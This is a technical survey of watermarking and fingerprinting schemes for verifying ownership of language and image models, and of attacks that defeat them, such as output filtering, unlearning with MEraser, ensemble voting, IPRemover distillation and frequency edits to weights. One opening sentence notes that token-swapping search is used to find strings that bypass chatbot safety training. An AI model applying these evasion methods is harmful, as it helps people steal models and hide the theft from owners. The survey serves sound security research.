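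Language models produce open-ended text, so they have no such boundaries between a few labels. Owners instead use a search algorithm that swaps tokens in a string, one after another, to make a chosen reply more likely. Attackers use the same algorithm to find strings that bypass a chatbot's safety training. ProFLingo puts an optimised string before a common-sense question so that the model answers wrongly, for example by saying that the sun rises in the north. RoFL starts with random tokens and records the model's reply. It then adjusts the string until the original model and some models fine-tuned from it all give that reply. For Llama 3.1 8B, the fine-tuned models were a Romanian version and a medical one.

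RoFL includes these derivatives because a string optimised for one model may not work on its descendants. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) argues that TRAP, an earlier scheme that optimises strings to make a model output a secret number, has this weakness. The paper's own queries restrict the model to a set of permitted answers, which makes replies easier to compare. Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise models by their writing style, but it can only choose among the models it was trained on, which may not include the one a verifier is testing.

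### Ten schemes against a hostile host

In September 2025, Nasery and colleagues attacked ten schemes that rely on black-box queries. Their adversary runs the service and knows everything about the scheme except the random choices behind the secret queries. Besides the schemes already described, they tested three that plant fixed answers in less obvious ways. Implicit Fingerprints trains the model to answer a natural request with a fitting sentence that has a code hidden in its wording. FPEdit and EditMF directly edit specific associations in the weights. With FPEdit, the phrase "ML CONFERENCE" might produce the name of a particular conference, and with EditMF, the model can name the hero of a novel that doesn't exist.

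In the tenth scheme, domain-specific watermarks, the owner trains the model to leave a statistical pattern in its replies on one subject, such as health, rather than to give fixed answers.

The team used Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with roughly one billion and eight billion parameters, and usually gave each model 16 or 128 secret queries. In the table, an attack's success rate is the share of queries it defeated. To measure utility, the team ran each attack on an unmarked model and compared the model's accuracy on their four benchmarks with and without the attack. This separates the attack's damage from any damage done by the watermark.

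| Scheme | Kind | Weaknesses the attacks used | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Planted | Exact matching, overconfidence, unnatural queries, leaking statistics | 100% |
| Chain & Hash | Planted | Exact matching, overconfidence | 100% |
| Perinucleus | Planted | Exact matching, overconfidence, leaking statistics | 100% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | Planted | Exact matching, overconfidence | 100% |
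| MergePrint | Planted | Exact matching, overconfidence, unnatural queries | 100% |
| FPEdit | Planted | Exact matching | 100% |
| EditMF | Planted | Exact matching | 94% |
| RoFL | Found | Unnatural queries | 100% |
| ProFLingo | Found | Unnatural queries | 100% |
| Domain-specific watermarks | Planted | Leaking statistics | 65% |

These are best cases for the adversary. When the verifier looked for FPEdit's answer anywhere in the reply, the attack defeated about 90% of the queries and reduced the model's utility by nearly 10%. When the verifier for EditMF asked each question in four wordings and needed only one correct reply, the attack's success rate on a Llama model fell to about 70%.

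A per-query success rate can also overstate how decisive an attack is. Under a looser check, the attack on Chain & Hash defeated 95% of 128 queries, so the model still gave the planted word for about six. If the owner had picked those words at random from a list of a thousand, the chance of an unrelated model matching six or more would be less than one in a hundred million, so the owner would still have very good evidence. To defeat a scheme whose planted answers are this unlikely to appear by chance, an adversary needs a success rate very close to 100%. The attacks reached that on most of the schemes, though sometimes only against a strict verifier.

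### Why the attacks worked

**Exact matching.** Most schemes with planted answers compare the reply with a fixed piece of text. The strictest check requires the reply to begin with that text. For example, the expected answer to "What is the capital of France?" might be "Paris". If the host blocks the model's first choice of opening word, the model may reply "The capital of France is Paris" and fail the check. A looser check, which accepts the word anywhere in the reply, would still find it. On Instructional Fingerprinting, the simplest attack of this kind defeated 80% of the queries under the strict check but only 38% under the loose one. A more elaborate attack, which identifies the word the model keeps returning to and makes it less likely, defeated 87.5% even under the loose check.

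Doing this to every reply hurts ordinary users, who sometimes want factual answers. Of the four benchmarks, the trivia test showed the largest drop in accuracy, because its questions call for short factual answers. Larger models generally lost less accuracy than smaller ones.

**Overconfidence.** The host can avoid much of this damage by intervening only when the model gives an answer an unusually high probability, which is a sign of memorisation. The host can see these probabilities because it runs the model. With this refinement, Nasery and colleagues defeated all of Instructional Fingerprinting's queries under the loose check while reducing the model's utility by less than 5%. FPEdit was harder to attack, partly because its method of editing the weights gave the planted answers lower probabilities.

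**Unnatural queries.** RoFL and ProFLingo don't plant anything, so the model has no memorised answer to be overconfident about. Their queries give them away instead. A standard measure of how strange a text looks is its log-perplexity under some language model:

log-perplexity = −(1/n)·Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Text with many improbable tokens has a high value. Without altering the copied model, the host can score every input with a small model and refuse those with the highest values. This score separated 128 RoFL queries almost perfectly from real chatbot conversations, and refusing them did not measurably reduce accuracy.

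Domain-specific watermarks can be checked with ordinary questions and don't require fixed answers. For each token, a secret key marks part of the vocabulary as "green", and the model learns to favour those tokens next. The verifier asks questions about health and counts the green tokens in the replies. But the trained model also favoured green tokens outside that domain. When it continued text from common English words, about 35% of the results showed the pattern at a level that only 1% of unmarked texts would reach. An adversary could therefore compare the model's token preferences in ordinary output with those of another model that uses the same tokens, and discourage the tokens that are likely to be green.

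This attack defeated 65% of the queries while keeping 92% of the model's utility, but a verifier would still easily detect the mark. Of 100 replies, 35 remained significant at the 1% level, whereas an unmarked model would produce about one. Chance could not plausibly explain that difference unless the replies were strongly dependent on each other. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier could combine many replies, and they consider this scheme more secure than the others. They add that an adversary who worked out the subject of the queries could refuse to discuss it. Refusing all health questions would annoy customers, though it might barely lower the model's scores on the four benchmarks.

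### Too well remembered or too easily forgotten

Strongly memorised answers are conspicuous to the host, so an owner might try to plant them more weakly. Nasery and colleagues argue that this creates another problem, because fine-tuning wipes out weakly memorised answers, possibly before the verifier asks for them.

In the Perinucleus experiments, the answers forgotten after fine-tuning tended to be those to which the marked model had given lower probabilities. The probabilities that the original model gave the question and answer made little difference, so an owner can't easily tell beforehand which pairs will last. Planting more queries causes a larger share of the answers to be forgotten. The safeguards keep the model close to the original, so each answer gets a smaller share of the permitted change, and its probability falls. Just over 60% of the answers survived with 8,192 planted, compared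 with 77% with 1,024.

This pattern comes from experiments, and nobody has shown that every planted answer must follow it. FPEdit and EditMF are the obvious candidates for an exception, because their answers are less conspicuous than those planted by ordinary training. Testing this would require fine-tuning the edited models and then attacking them, to see whether the answers survive the fine-tuning and are hard to detect in the attack. Nasery and colleagues attacked the edited models without fine-tuning them first. Both schemes would also need a verifier who accepts more than an exact phrase.

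### Erasing the answers or outvoting them

An adversary may be able to remove even a strongly memorised answer by training the model to forget it. *MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this without access to the secret queries. It first trains the stolen model on questions paired with unrelated answers, which breaks the link between particular inputs and particular replies. It then repairs the damage by training on sensible conversations. The two steps together use 900 examples.

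The team tested this on three planted schemes (Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash and one that uses rarely trained tokens) in three models with about seven billion parameters each. In all nine combinations, the share of planted answers the model still gave fell from 100% to 0%. The repair was less complete. With Instructional Fingerprinting, perplexity on ordinary text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting it, went from 4.80 to 7.31 for Llama 2 and from 4.26 to 9.10 for AmberChat. With the other two schemes, perplexity ended up lower than in the marked models.

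Surviving ordinary fine-tuning is little evidence that a fingerprint will survive a deliberate attempt to remove it. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning removed none of the planted answers in its tests, while MEraser removed 90% to 100%. MEraser also changes the weights themselves, so an adversary could publish the result openly, whereas the attacks by Nasery and colleagues work only while the adversary controls the service. But MEraser needed different training settings for each scheme, according to Fu and colleagues. An adversary who doesn't know the secret queries also can't check whether any still work.

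Fu and colleagues' own attacks do not change the weights and run the stolen model alongside two others. One attack uses the three models together to choose each token from candidates that at least two of them give a high probability. Only the model trained to produce a planted answer gives it a high probability, so the attack excludes it. In the other attack, each model writes a full reply, and the models vote on which reply is most natural. The table gives the average share of planted answers that each attack suppressed across six stolen models.

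| Planted scheme | Choosing tokens together | Voting on replies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 98% |
| Chain & Hash | 100% | 100% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | 100% | 78% |

Voting was least effective against Implicit Fingerprints, whose planted answers look most like normal ones. The other two models could carry different watermarks, so a thief with several stolen models could use them to filter the planted answers out of one another's output.

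Across six benchmarks, choosing tokens together matched or beat the best single model in the group. But the two helpers were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both free to download, and one of the supposedly stolen models was the older Llama 2 7B. An adversary with those helpers would have little reason to steal Llama 2, which is why Nasery and colleagues rule out such helpers in their threat model. The attack is harder when the stolen model is much better than anything else the adversary can run, because weaker helpers would block some of its best choices as well as its planted ones. Fu and colleagues' experiments don't show how much quality would be lost. Running three models for each reply also takes more compute than running one.

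### Planting more queries than an adversary can learn

A test can expose the secret queries it uses, so Nasery, Hayase and colleagues conservatively assume that each query is useless after one test, and they plant enough for many tests. They found that as few as ten queries separated marked from unmarked models fairly well. At ten queries per test, 24,576 queries would be enough for more than 2,400 tests, before allowing for any that fine-tuning removes.

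A large supply of secret queries also helps against customers who pool their copies. If every copy had its own queries, two customers could find the planted answers by looking for replies that differ. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues assign each query to a random subset of the copies, so that some planted answers are common to all the conspirators' models. For each copy, the verifier counts how many of the planted answers it receives were assigned to that copy, then names the copy with the highest count. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and three conspirators, this nearly always identified a guilty copy once there were more than 2,048 queries in total, or about 500 for each copy.

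They also prove that a large enough pool will work for any fixed number of conspirators K, although the number of queries in their guarantee grows as 2^K·K^(K+1). The proof assumes that the service passes on any answer that all the conspirators' copies give. The later attacks break this assumption by letting the host suppress an answer even when every copy agrees on it.

A large supply of secret queries helps against an adversary who learns particular queries, but the attacks by Nasery and colleagues work without learning any. They defeated Perinucleus completely with less than a 5% loss of utility. Planting more queries may even help the adversary. In a model with 4,096 Perinucleus queries, some of the planted words appeared unusually often in ordinary output, which would give an adversary a list of words to suppress.

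### Keeping part of the secret outside the model

In *iSeal*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues avoid running out of queries by training the model to decode a secret cipher. A registration authority chooses a key and uses it to set up a small encoder, which the owner keeps separate from the model. The encoder turns news sentences into strings of letters and digits, and the owner trains the model to recover the sentences. In each dispute, a judge encodes a different sentence, sends the result to the suspect service and measures how closely the reply resembles the original sentence.

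The judge looks for similarity rather than an exact match. The model also learns to reply in an error-correcting code, which lets the judge repair a limited number of altered characters. The conference paper reports that iSeal still identified all 12 test models after more than ten kinds of attack, while two older schemes dropped to 0% under some of them. The attacks included deleting words, replacing them with synonyms, paraphrasing the reply and training the model to forget one revealed query. Inputs encoded with a guessed key never triggered the test, even when the guess was nearly right.

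These tests are broader than the usual fine-tuning, and Xiong and colleagues call two of the guessing attacks adaptive. But they chose all the attacks themselves and did not test the most obvious one, refusing to answer the queries. A host might do this, as it can with RoFL's queries, because the encoded queries look nothing like natural language. Training the model to forget one query is also much milder than MEraser, which tries to remove all such trained responses at once. The security argument covers an adversary who has seen only a limited number of query-answer pairs, and it assumes that the encoder is linear.

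The loss in performance also varied between models. On a standard set of language tests, Llama 2 13B's score fell from 60% to 59%, but Mistral 7B's fell from 64% to 55%. Xiong and colleagues describe the loss as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with the result for Mistral.

### Spreading the evidence over many ordinary replies

Several recent schemes try to make both the query and the answer look normal. *ForgetMark* (2026) uses natural prompts, which look less strange than older queries, and trains the model to forget selected things, so a host has no fixed phrase to look for. *The Shape of Ownership* looks for a pattern in how the model organises its conclusions, and found it in all 57 combinations of models and conditions tested. These results show that the marks can work, but neither paper shows whether they would survive a host who had studied the scheme and tried to suppress its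 pattern.

The version with the most direct evidence is *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, a successor to the domain-specific watermark by the same team. Its main experiments use the whole French language as the secret query. The model favours green tokens whenever it writes French, and the verifier combines the replies to many questions. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green and N_G of the L tokens in the replies are green, the basic test score is

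z = (N_G − γ·L) / √(γ·(1 − γ)·L)

An unmarked model scores around 0 and rarely above 3. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and an attack has weakened the mark until only 30% of the model's tokens are green. One reply of 200 tokens would contain about 60 green tokens instead of 50, for a score of 1.6, which an unmarked model could also get. Fifty such replies would contain about 3,000 instead of 2,500, for a score of 11.5. Because the verifier can make up for a weak pattern by asking more questions, the adversary must remove almost all of it to avoid detection.

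With 1,000 queries, the team detected the mark every time in 25 ordinary deployment scenarios and five targeted attacks of its own design. Nasery and colleagues, who were outside the team, ran an adaptive attack on the earlier version, but enough of the pattern remained for a patient verifier to detect. This approach has the best record so far among these defenses against a hostile host.

The watermark makes the model's French worse. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on multiple-choice French benchmarks fell only from 0.64 to 0.61, much as the original paper had suggested. But when the model wrote stories from 500 French prompts, perplexity rose from 4.63 to 28.27, and the average rating from a language model judge fell from 7.76 to 3.73. The figure labelled perplexity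 in the original evaluation was actually a different quantity. At half strength, the watermark still more than doubled perplexity, and at a quarter strength the verifier could no longer detect it reliably.

Hwang and colleagues' remedy is to favour a green token only if the original model scored it almost as high as its top choice. They prove that, of two equally strong marks, the one on more plausible tokens pushes the model less towards unlikely words. In their experiments, the method produced better text at the same reliability of detection. The verifier counts only the places where the original model gave at least two tokens nearly equal top scores, so the owner must keep the original model to find these places.

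The improved mark was tested against changes in sampling, quantisation, pruning and fine-tuning, but not against an adversary who knows the scheme. The evidence lies in places where several words fit about equally well. A host who could recognise those places, perhaps with the help of another model, might disrupt the evidence by choosing among the words at random, and users would hardly notice.

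## Attacks that must defeat watermarks and fingerprints together

An adversary can suppress planted answers, refuse strange queries or scramble a watermark in the weights, but each of these attacks works against only some kinds of evidence. An owner can prepare several kinds and needs only one test to succeed, so the adversary has to make every test fail, usually without knowing which ones the owner has prepared.

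The adversary can't be sure when the attack is complete, because the owner can compute new fingerprints long after the theft, perhaps with a method invented since then.

Zong and colleagues designed their attack, IPRemover, to defeat watermarks and fingerprints together, and they knew of no earlier attack on both. They point out that most known ways of removing watermarks, such as retraining the model for a different task, had failed against fingerprints.

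### What each attack leaves standing

The table shows how the main attacks affect the kinds of evidence described so far. "Fresh training" means training a new model from random weights to imitate the stolen one.

| Evidence | Function-preserving rewriting | Ordinary fine-tuning | Filtering by the host | Fresh training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the weights | Unreadable until the verifier restores the layout | Usually survives | Survives | Lost |
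| Fingerprint from the weights | Usually survives | Survives, but can weaken after very long training | Survives | Lost |
| Planted answers to secret queries | Survive | Anywhere from 9% to 97% survived in one set of tests | Mostly lost | Usually lost, unless the owner designed them to pass to imitators |
| Found answers to secret queries | Survive | Survive if the owner chose the queries with enough margin | Mostly lost | Some pass to imitators |
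| Statistical pattern in replies | Survives | Survived in tests | Weaker, but detectable over many replies | May pass to imitators |

Rewriting leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so it can't affect any test that uses only those outputs. Filtering hides the model's behaviour but leaves the weights unchanged, so a verifier who obtains them can still read a watermark or compute a fingerprint. Although *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) proposes a black-box fingerprint, it describes white-box fingerprints as considerably more reliable. Watermarks in the weights are less dependable. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023), which surveys sixteen ownership schemes, describes them as known to lack robustness.

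An adversary could combine attacks by rewriting the weights, training away the planted answers with a method like MEraser, and filtering out any verification queries that still worked. But MEraser targets only planted answers and needs little training, so the copy would probably still match the original on a fingerprint computed from the weights.

Some attacks target only fingerprints. *RemovalNet* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes the stolen model so that its internal states and decision boundaries move away from the original's while its answers on ordinary inputs stay correct. The attack needed only 400 training examples and up to 85% less computation than methods that train an imitation. The team tested it on four fingerprinting methods that compare how models behave. Because the attack starts from the stolen weights, a fingerprint of the weights themselves might survive it, and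 so might a watermark.

Fresh training is the only attack in the table that reliably destroys both watermarks and fingerprints in the weights. Evidence can then survive only by passing from a model to others trained to imitate it, and IPRemover is designed to prevent that transfer too.

### Peculiar decisions as the common weakness

Zong and colleagues argue that watermarks and fingerprints work in much the same way, because both rely on peculiarities in a model's decisions. A fingerprint uses peculiarities the model already has, and a watermark adds new ones. In either case, the verifier checks whether the suspect model has the same peculiarities.

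They sort these peculiarities by the inputs that reveal them. Some appear on inputs from the model's normal task, such as photographs of animals for an animal classifier, and others on inputs far outside it, such as patterned noise. Most schemes use the transition between the two, where they find adversarial examples, which are normal pictures changed slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer.

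An adversary who knew which inputs the verifier would use could change the model's decisions on those inputs alone. Without that knowledge, the adversary would have to change its decisions on almost all inputs, which would ruin the model. IPRemover instead builds a new model that learns the task from the stolen one but is unlikely to acquire the same peculiarities.

The attack has three stages. The adversary first makes synthetic training pictures with small image generators, adjusting them until the stolen model assigns their pictures to the intended classes and the pictures roughly match averages stored in the stolen model from its original training data. The adversary then trains a new model from random weights on these pictures. Finally, the adversary trains the new model on the stolen model's output probabilities, blended with the new model's own predictions so that it doesn't copy the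 stolen model too closely.

This account of ownership tests leaves out marks in the weights, which don't depend on decisions. But those marks would disappear anyway, because the new model contains none of the stolen weights.

### The six schemes

Zong and colleagues tested IPRemover on three fingerprints and three watermarks. They chose watermarks designed to carry over to models trained to imitate the original, since other watermarks would not survive training a new model.

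- **IPGuard** is the fingerprint that compares two models' answers near the boundaries between classes.
- **DeepJudge** is a fingerprint that measures how differently two models respond to adversarial examples, using several distances.
- **MetaFinger** is a fingerprint made of noisy pictures that the owner's model and its copies classify correctly but independent models often do not.
- **Entangled watermarks** make the model process secret queries and ordinary pictures in similar ways internally, so that an imitator learns the planted answers along with the task.
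- **CosWM** hides a wave-like signal in the model's output probabilities, which a model trained on those probabilities picks up.
- **Adversarial frontier stitching** trains the model to classify certain adversarial examples correctly and then uses them as secret queries.

The most detailed experiment used MetaFinger and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The owner's model correctly classified 90.92% of the ordinary test photographs and all 100 of MetaFinger's noisy pictures. Zong and colleagues set the cut-off at 62%, the highest score they obtained from an independent model. They then compared IPRemover with plain distillation on unrelated pictures.

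| Method | Accuracy | MetaFinger match | Copies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on traffic signs | 85.32% | 85.33% | 3 of 3 |
| Distillation on photographs from other classes | 89.37% | 98.67% | 3 of 3 |
| IPRemover, no real data | 82.98% | 44.33% | 0 of 3 |
| IPRemover with 1% of the original training data | 84.59% | 39.67% | 0 of 3 |
| IPRemover with 5% of the original training data | 87.40% | 33.00% | 0 of 3 |

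Plain distillation gave more accurate copies than IPRemover without real data, but MetaFinger detected every distilled copy. Real data made IPRemover's copies more accurate and less like the original. An adversary with 2,500 of the owner's 50,000 training photographs could make a copy that lost only 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

For the other five schemes, Zong and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and a 43-class set of German traffic signs, with the same attack settings throughout. DeepJudge flags a suspect model when its distance from the original is too small, while the other tests flag a model when its score is too high.

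| Test | Pictures | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Test flags a score | Copy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | CIFAR-10 | 93.25% | 83.71% | Above 0 | 0 |
| DeepJudge, robustness distance | CIFAR-10 | 93.25% | 83.71% | Below 0.326 | 0.426 |
| DeepJudge, output distance | CIFAR-10 | 93.25% | 83.71% | Below 0.217 | 0.282 |
| Entangled watermarks | CIFAR-10 | 92.16% | 83.65% | Above 10% | 5.22% |
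| Frontier stitching | CIFAR-10 | 93.30% | 85.24% | Above 87% | 84.00% |
| CosWM | CIFAR-10 | 82.40% | 75.23% | Above 8.0 | 1.85 |
| IPGuard | Traffic signs | 97.24% | 91.66% | Above 0.03 | 0.060 |
| DeepJudge, robustness distance | Traffic signs | 97.24% | 91.66% | Below 0.133 | 0.271 |
| DeepJudge, output distance | Traffic signs | 97.24% | 91.66% | Below 0.079 | 0.156 |
| Entangled watermarks | Traffic signs | 96.67% | 90.77% | Above 2.33% | 0.89% |
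| Frontier stitching | Traffic signs | 96.95% | 90.48% | Above 77% | 68.33% |

### How complete the success was

Zong and colleagues conclude that IPRemover bypassed every scheme, but in their table the traffic-sign copies scored 0.060 on IPGuard, twice the cut-off. An owner needs only one successful test, so the owner would have won this case under the paper's rule.

They reply that a cut-off so close to zero would be unreliable in practice, and would probably rise if they tested more than the two independent models they used for each fingerprint in the table. This is a fair objection to IPGuard, because with two models and no other assumptions, a third independent model has a one-in-three chance of scoring higher than both. No court should accept that risk of a false accusation. But the objection doesn't establish that the copy would escape a properly calibrated test, since a cut-off based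 on a hundred models might be 0.05 or 0.10.

The small number of independent models makes the result more convincing for the fingerprints that the copies evaded. The cut-off was the most suspicious score from any independent model, so adding more models could only make it easier for a copy to pass. DeepJudge measured the copies as further from the original than the nearest independent model was. Part of that distance may come from the copies' lower accuracy, because a model that makes more mistakes will disagree with the original more often.

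Zong and colleagues also found that DeepJudge could hardly tell copies from independent models when they made its adversarial examples with three or more iterations. These examples fooled the independent models too, so all the distances fell close to zero. Zong and colleagues suspect this happened because they had normalized their input images, which is common practice.

Among the watermarks, frontier stitching on CIFAR-10 came closest to detecting the copies, which scored 84% against a cut-off of 87%. The expected answers in this scheme are the correct labels, so an independent model that classifies well presumably gets many of them right. This would make it hard for the owner to tell independent models from copies by their scores.

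The experiments also didn't test any copy against both a watermark and a fingerprint from the same original. The fingerprints came from unmarked models, and each watermark was in a separate model. It's still plausible that one copy would evade several tests, because the experiments used the same settings for every scheme.

The pictures were at most 48 pixels across, and the attack may be much harder on larger models. The attack makes its synthetic pictures more realistic by using the averages stored in batch normalisation, a component of many image classifiers. Today's language models generally use forms of normalisation that store no such averages.

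### Whether the price would deter a thief

Without real data, the copies lost between 5.6 and 9.5 percentage points of accuracy. In the IPGuard and DeepJudge tests, the error rate more than doubled on CIFAR-10 photographs, from 6.75% to 16.29%, and tripled on traffic signs, from 2.76% to 8.34%. A carmaker would be unlikely to accept a copy that misread three times as many signs, but someone selling cheap photo-sorting software might not mind the extra errors.

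The adversary should compare the copy with the best model it could have obtained honestly. An adversary with no data can't train anything, so an 83% accurate classifier may be well worth stealing. But an adversary with 5% of the original data might be able to train a fairly good model itself by combining its labelled photographs with unlabelled ones from elsewhere. Zong and colleagues don't report how accurate such a model would be, so we can't tell from their 87.40% figure how much the theft was worth.

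For CIFAR-10, the adversary in IPRemover generated 50,000 pictures, as many as in the original training set, and then trained a new model on them. The adversary therefore doesn't have to collect and label data, but still needs the computing power to generate the pictures and train the model. This would suit someone stealing a medical classifier trained on rare scans, but would be less useful for a model that was expensive mainly because of the computing power it needed.

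Zong and colleagues say the accuracy losses are upper bounds, because an adversary who knew which scheme protected the model could adjust the attack to it. But an owner who knew about IPRemover could also design queries to survive it, and the experiments didn't include such an owner.

### Looking for the synthetic data

IPRemover moves the evidence of theft from the model to its training data. Zong and colleagues argued that if an adversary trained a model only on the synthetic pictures, without the final imitation stage, the owner would have no claim because nobody could show that the pictures came from the stolen model.

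In *Detecting Generative Model Inversion Attacks for Protecting Intellectual Property* (2025), Yu, Zong and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on IPRemover, propose a detector called InverseDataInspector. It combines features of the suspect's training data with features of the owner's model and uses a classifier to decide whether the data came from that model. They report high performance, including on pictures made by methods not seen in the classifier's training.

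The owner would have to get the suspect model's training data through the courts. An adversary willing to steal a model might also delete the synthetic pictures and hand over ordinary photographs in their place. To detect this, the verifier would have to check that the disclosed data could have produced the suspect model, perhaps by training another model on it. The detector is therefore more useful against a company that has to keep honest records than against an anonymous thief.

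Researchers have used a similar strategy against marks in datasets, which let the owner show that someone trained a model on the data. *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes Escaping DOV, an attack that first trains a model on the protected data and then passes its knowledge to a second model through unrelated pictures. The reasoning is similar to IPRemover's: the marks are subtle and have little to do with the main task, so the second model can learn the task without them.

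### Overwriting the fine detail

A much less demanding attack edits the stolen weights directly and needs no data or training. *Rethinking Removal Attack and Fingerprinting Defense for Model Intellectual Property Protection* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack on image classifiers. The attack separates each small grid of weights into low frequencies, which describe the grid's broad shape, and high frequencies, which describe its fine detail. It then overwrites the high frequencies and converts the result back into weights. This changes the weights throughout the affected layer but has little effect on accuracy.

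The team tested the attack on AlexNet, an older image classifier, with CIFAR-10. The table gives each scheme's match with the original after the attack; every match was 100% before the attack.

| Scheme | Kind | Accuracy before and after | Match after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | Watermark in the weights | 83.09%, 82.21% | 69.14% |
| IPGuard | Fingerprint from decisions | 88.33%, 87.61% | 39.10% |
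| DeepFool | Fingerprint from decisions | 88.33%, 87.61% | 51.52% |
| Universal perturbations | Fingerprint from decisions | 88.33%, 87.61% | 44.64% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Fingerprint from the weights | 88.33%, 87.61% | 46.87% |

Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, compared with up to 9.5 points for IPRemover. But Zhang and colleagues count a large drop in the match as a defeat, and they don't show that the copies now score like independent models.

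A verifier with a sensible cut-off might still have caught the copy with either the watermark or IPGuard. The watermark's score of 69.14% is almost exactly the share of bits that stayed correct in the most damaging of Uchida and colleagues' overwriting tests. If the message had the usual 256 bits, that score would still be strong evidence of copying. In Zong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, independent models matched none of IPGuard's queries. That test used a different classifier, but the copy's 39.10% match would still look highly suspicious next to zero.

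A stronger edit might have worked better. As Zhang and colleagues made the edit larger, IPGuard's match fell steadily from 72.00% to 39.10%, while accuracy fell only from 88.02% to 87.61%. They tested no larger edits, so we don't know whether the match would have fallen to the level of independent models before accuracy collapsed.

Their proposed defence is a fingerprint that uses only the low and middle frequencies of an early layer. It kept a 100% match after the attack, but this was guaranteed by design, because the attack altered the highest third of the frequencies, which the fingerprint ignored. When the fingerprint included four-fifths of the frequencies, the match fell to 56.50%.

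They also tried an adaptive attack, in which an adversary who knows about the fingerprint changes frequencies at random. To push the match below 50%, the adversary had to alter 40% of them, which reduced accuracy to 31.69%. An adversary could instead reorder the grids of weights, because the fingerprint lists them in order. That would presumably lower the score sharply without reducing accuracy, unless the verifier put the grids back in order first.

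The two attacks in this section have very different requirements, and the defence against one doesn't help with the other. Zhang and colleagues assume that the cost will deter the adversary from generating data and training a new model. That assumption excludes IPRemover, which would replace the layer that their fingerprint uses. Independently trained AlexNets matched at only 2.51%, and a freshly trained copy would probably score about the same.

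### No joint test on language models

No published experiment seems to have tested an attack that had to defeat both a watermark and a fingerprint in the same language model. Zong and colleagues leave areas other than image recognition to future work. Zhang and colleagues say their frequency method has limited use on networks whose weights lack a spatial or sequential structure. The neurons in a language model's layers can usually be reordered without changing its output, so a high frequency across them has no particular meaning.

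Nasery and colleagues come closest to a combined attack with their attacks on ten schemes, but they matched each attack to the scheme. One host could suppress confident answers and refuse unnatural queries at the same time, but the published results don't include the combined effect on users. The verifier in these tests had only black-box access, so the host never had to defeat a fingerprint computed from the weights.

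Other tests are narrower. *SEAL*, for instance, considers five attacks on its watermark: two forms of fine-tuning, plus distillation, quantisation and merging. Its adversary knows how the watermark works but has to defeat only that watermark.

An adversary could adapt IPRemover to language models by having the stolen model write a large amount of text, rather than reconstruct pictures, and training a new model on that text. This would remove any evidence in the weights, and the adversary could filter the text to weaken evidence in the new model's behaviour. But ordinary text is already plentiful, and training the new model would take much of the computing power that made the original expensive. For large language models, a joint attack that needed less computing power would be more worrying.

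### How much a second test adds

Suppose an owner has two tests, A and B, and an adversary can make each of them fail with a probability of 90%. The chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

If an attack has a 90% chance of defeating the watermark test and a 90% chance of defeating the fingerprint test, and the failures are independent, it has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of defeating both. If the attack defeats both tests whenever it defeats either, that chance is 90%, so the second test adds nothing.

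| How the failures are related | Both tests fail | At least one test succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| They overlap as little as possible | 80% | 20% |
| They are independent | 81% | 19% |
| One attack defeats both | 90% | 10% |

Even in the best case, two weak tests catch only one thief in five. Ten such tests would catch about 65% of thieves if their failures were independent, but only 10% if one attack defeated them all. So if all tests of a model's behaviour rely on the same sort of peculiarity, as the view behind IPRemover suggests, adding more of them may hardly help.

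The owner gains more by choosing tests with different weaknesses. Two schemes that plant short factual answers will both fail if the host suppresses confident words. It is better to pair a planted answer with a fingerprint from the weights, because the fingerprint survives output filtering and the answer survives rewriting of the weights. This pair also suits the likely course of a dispute, in which queries to the service come first and an inspection of the weights comes later. FedIPR, an earlier scheme that Zhang and colleagues mention, similarly combines a watermark for black-box access with one for white-box access.

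Extra tests also raise the chance of a false accusation. If two tests each wrongly flag 1% of unrelated models, and the owner wins when either succeeds, the combined false-positive rate is 1.99% if their errors are independent and 2% if they never wrongly flag the same model. With twenty independent tests, the rate is about 18%. An owner who tries many fingerprints on a suspect model and reports only the one that succeeded could therefore accuse an innocent developer quite easily.

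The owner can prevent this by making each test stricter. For two tests, a false-positive rate of 0.5% each keeps the total at or below 1%. This is easy with planted answers. If an unrelated model has a one-in-ten chance of giving the planted answer to each of 100 queries, raising the pass mark from 18 matches to 19 cuts the rate from about 1% to about 0.5%. It is hard for a fingerprint whose owner has only a few independent models for comparison, because even twenty models are too few to measure a rate of 0.5%.

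A cautious judge might instead require both tests to succeed. If their errors are independent, the false-positive rate would fall to 0.01%, but the adversary would need to defeat only one test. An adversary that defeats each test 90% of the time would escape 99% of the time. The owner's advantage therefore depends on how the tests are combined, and it disappears if all of them must succeed.

### Whether protections interfere with each other

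This arithmetic assumes that each test works as well in combination as alone. A model may also need protections unrelated to ownership, and some of these damage watermarks.

Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained more than a thousand small image classifiers to study how ownership tests interact with two other protections. One was differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any single training example. The other was adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist inputs altered to fool it.

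Differential privacy conflicted with planted answers because it limits how much a model memorises individual examples, and a model has to memorise each planted answer as an unusual example. The table gives the share of 100 planted answers that the models still produced.

| Pictures | Watermark alone | With differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97% | 36% |
| Clothing | 99% | 30% |
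| CIFAR-10 | 97% | 12% |

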